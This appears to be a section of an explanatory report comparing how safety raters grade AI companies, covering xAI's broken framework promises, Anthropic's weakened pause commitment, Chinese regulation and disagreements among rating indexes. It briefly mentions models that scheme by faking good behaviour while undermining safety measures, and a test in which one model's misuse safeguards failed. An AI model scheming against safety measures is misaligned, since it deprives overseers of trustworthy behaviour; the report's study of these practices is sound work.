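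The finding about xAI's safety team is also less certain than it sounds, because xAI didn't answer the survey, which asks companies about their safety teams. Z.ai did answer, reporting a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, and the experts raised its framework grade slightly for having a dedicated team. They did the same for Alibaba Cloud, which hadn't answered, so a company can also get this credit from public evidence. xAI has published little that would earn it. The Future of Life Institute counts 46 research publications on extreme risks from Anthropic since 2023 and none from xAI.

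xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and still claimed to have it in court a year later. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and told a jury in 2026 that it "could kill us all". The experts saw little sign of this concern in how xAI behaves.

The experts objected to what Mistral's leaders say. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argues that large companies use them to win rules that keep smaller rivals out. He thinks AI's influence on how people think and vote is the bigger danger. Mistral's F for existential safety partly reflects this disagreement, since the panel takes the risk seriously and Mensch thinks it has little scientific basis. Mistral also got an F for current harms,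 where its models did poorly on safety benchmarks that don't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

The institute accuses DeepSeek of deferring to regulators instead of having a safety strategy, and calls this "complete passivity". It makes the same criticism, word for word, of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the criticism doesn't distinguish DeepSeek from those companies. Chinese companies face different rules. They must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before launch, and the authorities can fine them up to 5% of turnover. The institute gave the panel a guide to these rules and let each expert decide how much allowance to make. DeepSeek also may not be free to say much publicly, since Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told it not to speak to the media without approval.

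Those rules are only a partial excuse. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier AI, so a company can comply with the law without addressing them. Z.ai, which works under the same national laws, answered most of the survey.

### Anthropic's weaker pause commitment

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risks acceptable. In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and it did not make this conditional on what other companies were doing.

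Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It will delay development if necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the commitment ends if Anthropic decides that a competitor has nearly caught up.

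According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic reasons that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so strict measures at one company might not reduce it and could even be counterproductive. This argument is serious because if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the less careful ones set the pace. But every company can make the same argument, and if each will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. The panel warned of a "collective race to the bottom".

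Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, while it has strong commercial reasons to continue. As one check, the policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that competitors already pose. This gives them real power when the temptation to continue is greatest.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a coordinated pause. The pause would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. The institute objects that neither company has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Russell went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The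 new wording may permit such releases, but that doesn't mean the companies plan them.

One expert on the panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the institute's summary attributes this to "reviewers" and applies it to four companies. The dates support only part of the charge. OpenAI had written in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind had also weakened its wording in stages, from saying that it "would" put work on hold, to saying that it might, to making no commitment. Meta fits the charge better, since in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change, it replaced the instruction to stop work at its highest threshold with one to "develop with mitigations". But the timing alone doesn't show that Meta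 was following Anthropic.

The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to restore its pause commitment. In the first edition of the index after the company dropped that commitment, the panel raised its grade for safety frameworks from a C+ to a B-. The experts praised the policy's detail and its provisions for outside review. Anthropic now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with an outside reviewer if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These improvements make the company's decisions easier to inspect but don't oblige it to stop, so Anthropic is less tightly bound than it was when it had the lower grade.

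## Checks on conduct, and where the ratings agree and differ

A company can break a promise without removing it from its framework. Outsiders rarely catch this, because companies do most of what they promise in these documents privately. Among the startups, xAI is the one for which outsiders have been able to compare most directly what its framework says with what it does.

### xAI's promises and its releases

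xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. Stelling and colleagues, who wrote SaferAI's paper, treat this as a broken commitment, since xAI had promised in its framework to share test results. xAI has a partial defence, because its February draft didn't cover models already in development, and work on Grok 4 may have started by then. But if xAI had updated the draft on time, a newer text would have been in force about two months before Grok 4 came out.

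The draft also contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and xAI left them out of the final framework a month later. The two numerical limits it kept don't measure what a model can do. xAI wrote that outside testers had found its models less capable of cyberattacks than a human professional, so it would rely on the models to refuse such requests. That finding might be a good argument that the old thresholds were too low, but xAI didn't make that argument. A company should explain why it removes a limit that its newest model has just passed.

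xAI also made its promise about test results harder to break. In the August text, benchmark results were among the things it "may publish", and it would share them with "relevant audiences". Even so, it soon broke the new framework. Citing company documents, The Information reported that xAI had violated the policy's terms when it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, had pointed out the violation.

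xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published more since then. On its website, in xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company states that it publishes detailed model cards for all its frontier models. It has also rewritten its framework twice. The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI refers there to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no numbers for them. It is more specific about security, where it names the standards it follows and commits to encrypting model weights. The section on governance is very short.

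Publishing more model cards has not satisfied the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. One found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. The panel also gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photos. Safety frameworks deal with much larger disasters, so a company could follow one fully and still cause this kind of harm.

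### Ratings of what companies do and disclose

AI Lab Watch scored conduct more directly than SaferAI does. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman rated seven companies in seven weighted categories and gave Anthropic 27%, xAI 3% and DeepSeek 1%. The most heavily weighted category was testing models for dangerous capabilities. Together, that category and safety research made up more than three-quarters of Anthropic's total. Anthropic got only 3% for preparing for models that scheme, meaning models that fake good behaviour while undermining safety measures. xAI earned most of its 3% by sharing information about risks.

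Stein-Perlman calls the scores "largely judgment calls" and stands by his written comments more than his numbers. He last updated the site in September 2025, so his ratings are now mainly of historical interest.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a broader scope. It scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to their whistleblower policies. IBM got 95, although it has never published a framework for severe risks. Anthropic came fourth, at the top of a middle group that averaged 36. DeepSeek scored 32. Mistral was in the bottom group, which averaged 15, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

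None of these four startups submitted its own report, so the researchers compiled the reports themselves (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, partly because they could use them to publish new information, so the startups might have scored better if they had taken part. The researchers scored each company on one flagship model. For xAI this was Grok 3, so the missing Grok 4 model card didn't count against it.

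Earlier, in 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had complied, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and the average was 53%. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Magic had not signed.

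Inflection AI, the other startup that had signed, scored 11 out of 30 points (37%). Four of those points were for commitments about watermarking audio and images, which many companies met only because they made no models that generate either. Inflection earned one point that Anthropic and OpenAI missed, for giving its trust and safety team real authority. The study is a fair test of what companies can show they have done, but a zero may only mean that a company published no evidence. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time before discussing the rest.

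A UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026 compared how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta manage risk with recommended practices. It found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and needed better documentation and controls, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic was the only one of the four founded since 2020.

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, but outsiders can also test the models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested safeguards against dangerous misuse. Claude Fable 5's held and Grok 4.5's did not, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, so it could check things that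 public documents couldn't settle. The companies could redact what they had shared or drop out without public notice. The report doesn't rank the companies because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

### The startups across the raters

| Rater and date | What it measures | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, frameworks as of late 2025 | Commitments in the framework | 34%, 1st of 12 | 16%, joint 8th | No framework | No framework | 11%, 10th |
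| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Wider safety practice | C+, 1st of 9 | F, 7th | F, 8th | F, 9th | Not rated |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Work on extreme risks | 27%, 1st of 7 | 3%, joint 5th | 1%, 7th | Not rated | Not rated |
| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Public disclosure | 4th of 13 | 14 out of 100, joint last | 32 out of 100 | 11th of 13 | Not rated |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | White House commitments | 80%, 2nd of 16 | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

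Anthropic comes first or second wherever raters score safety practice. It does less well on general transparency, where companies such as IBM disclose much more about how they build their models.

The order of the other startups depends on what the rater measures. DeepSeek beats xAI by 18 points on transparency but trails it in the AI Safety Index. One reason is that DeepSeek releases its models' weights, and companies that do so tend to disclose more. xAI and Mistral earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

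The Future of Life Institute also grades information sharing, but its indicators cover matters such as voluntary safety commitments and incident reports, not training data or computing power. xAI did slightly better than DeepSeek in that domain. xAI's D for safety frameworks, against DeepSeek's F, accounts for about 0.17 points of its 0.18-point overall lead. A company that has published a weak framework and broken it at least once can therefore rank above one that never wrote a framework.

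Raters also disagree about two of the older companies. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%, and the Future of Life Institute gives Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a C. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on written commitments. Meta describes in detail how its models might contribute to a disaster and commits more firmly to monitoring them after release. Google DeepMind relies more on words like "may", and in the version SaferAI scored, it had replaced the names of three internal councils with a vague reference to an "appropriate governance function".

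The other two raters also give credit for research and testing, where Google DeepMind is far ahead. A company's position therefore depends heavily on whether raters count its research and testing or only its promises.

### How far the raters are independent

Three raters put Anthropic first, but they share some source material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The Future of Life Institute bases its safety framework grades on SaferAI's indicators and on evidence SaferAI supplied. For its existential safety grades, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, which it has extended with newer papers. The institute's own panel grades both domains, so the experts can disagree with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but they are less likely to notice something that both of them missed.

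This borrowing doesn't explain Anthropic's lead in the index. If the institute dropped both domains, Anthropic would still come first, and its lead over OpenAI would grow from about 0.4 points to more than half a point, judging by the published letter grades.

The two academic studies are also related. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the first edition of the transparency index.

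Much of the evidence against xAI comes from one person, Stein-Perlman, through his site AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues cite the site for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft, and Stein-Perlman also pointed out the violation involving Grok Code Fast 1. Both findings may well be right, since anyone can compare xAI's documents. But he no longer updates the site, and none of the other raters regularly checks each new release against xAI's own framework, so any later violations may have gone unnoticed.

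A more basic problem is that the raters mostly read the same public documents. Anthropic publishes a lot about extreme risks, which is what SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute look for. If its public account of itself were too flattering, all three would probably overrate it. METR's inside access and FAR.AI's tests are more useful here because they don't depend on a company's description of its own work.

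### Whether ratings change conduct

Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessments may push companies to improve, because a company's reputation affects whom it can hire and how regulators treat it. They also warn that a company might make strong commitments mainly to look good.

The best evidence that ratings have an effect comes from the transparency index. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Wan and colleagues report that in the second edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Companies published much of it in reports they wrote for the index, so they probably would not have released all of it otherwise.

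In 2025 the average score fell to about 40, and only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Part of the decline came from changes to the scoring, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and several others were stricter. But some companies also became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

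Disclosure is much easier for a company than delaying a model, and the record on del

ays is poor. The top four companies in the AI Safety Index have all weakened their commitments to pause. Anthropic's framework grade rose afterwards, which gives the company little reason to restore the promise it dropped.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute credits it with a more detailed framework and more testing of its models. But Meta revised that framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and its score on the transparency index fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025. This record doesn't show whether the ratings made Meta more careful.

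xAI's grade fell, and it stopped answering the index's survey. Yet its framework has improved on the protection of model weights, where SaferAI had given it 0% and xAI now describes several specific measures. It may have been responding to SaferAI, but the EU's Code of Practice seems a likelier cause, since xAI cites it as the basis for its risk categories.

Ratings may have more influence through the law than through reputation, because a company can't opt out of a legal requirement as easily as it can ignore a low score or decline to fill in a survey, as xAI did. Wan and colleagues write that the European Union drew on their 2023 index for the AI Act's transparency requirements, and that a bill in the US Congress did the same.
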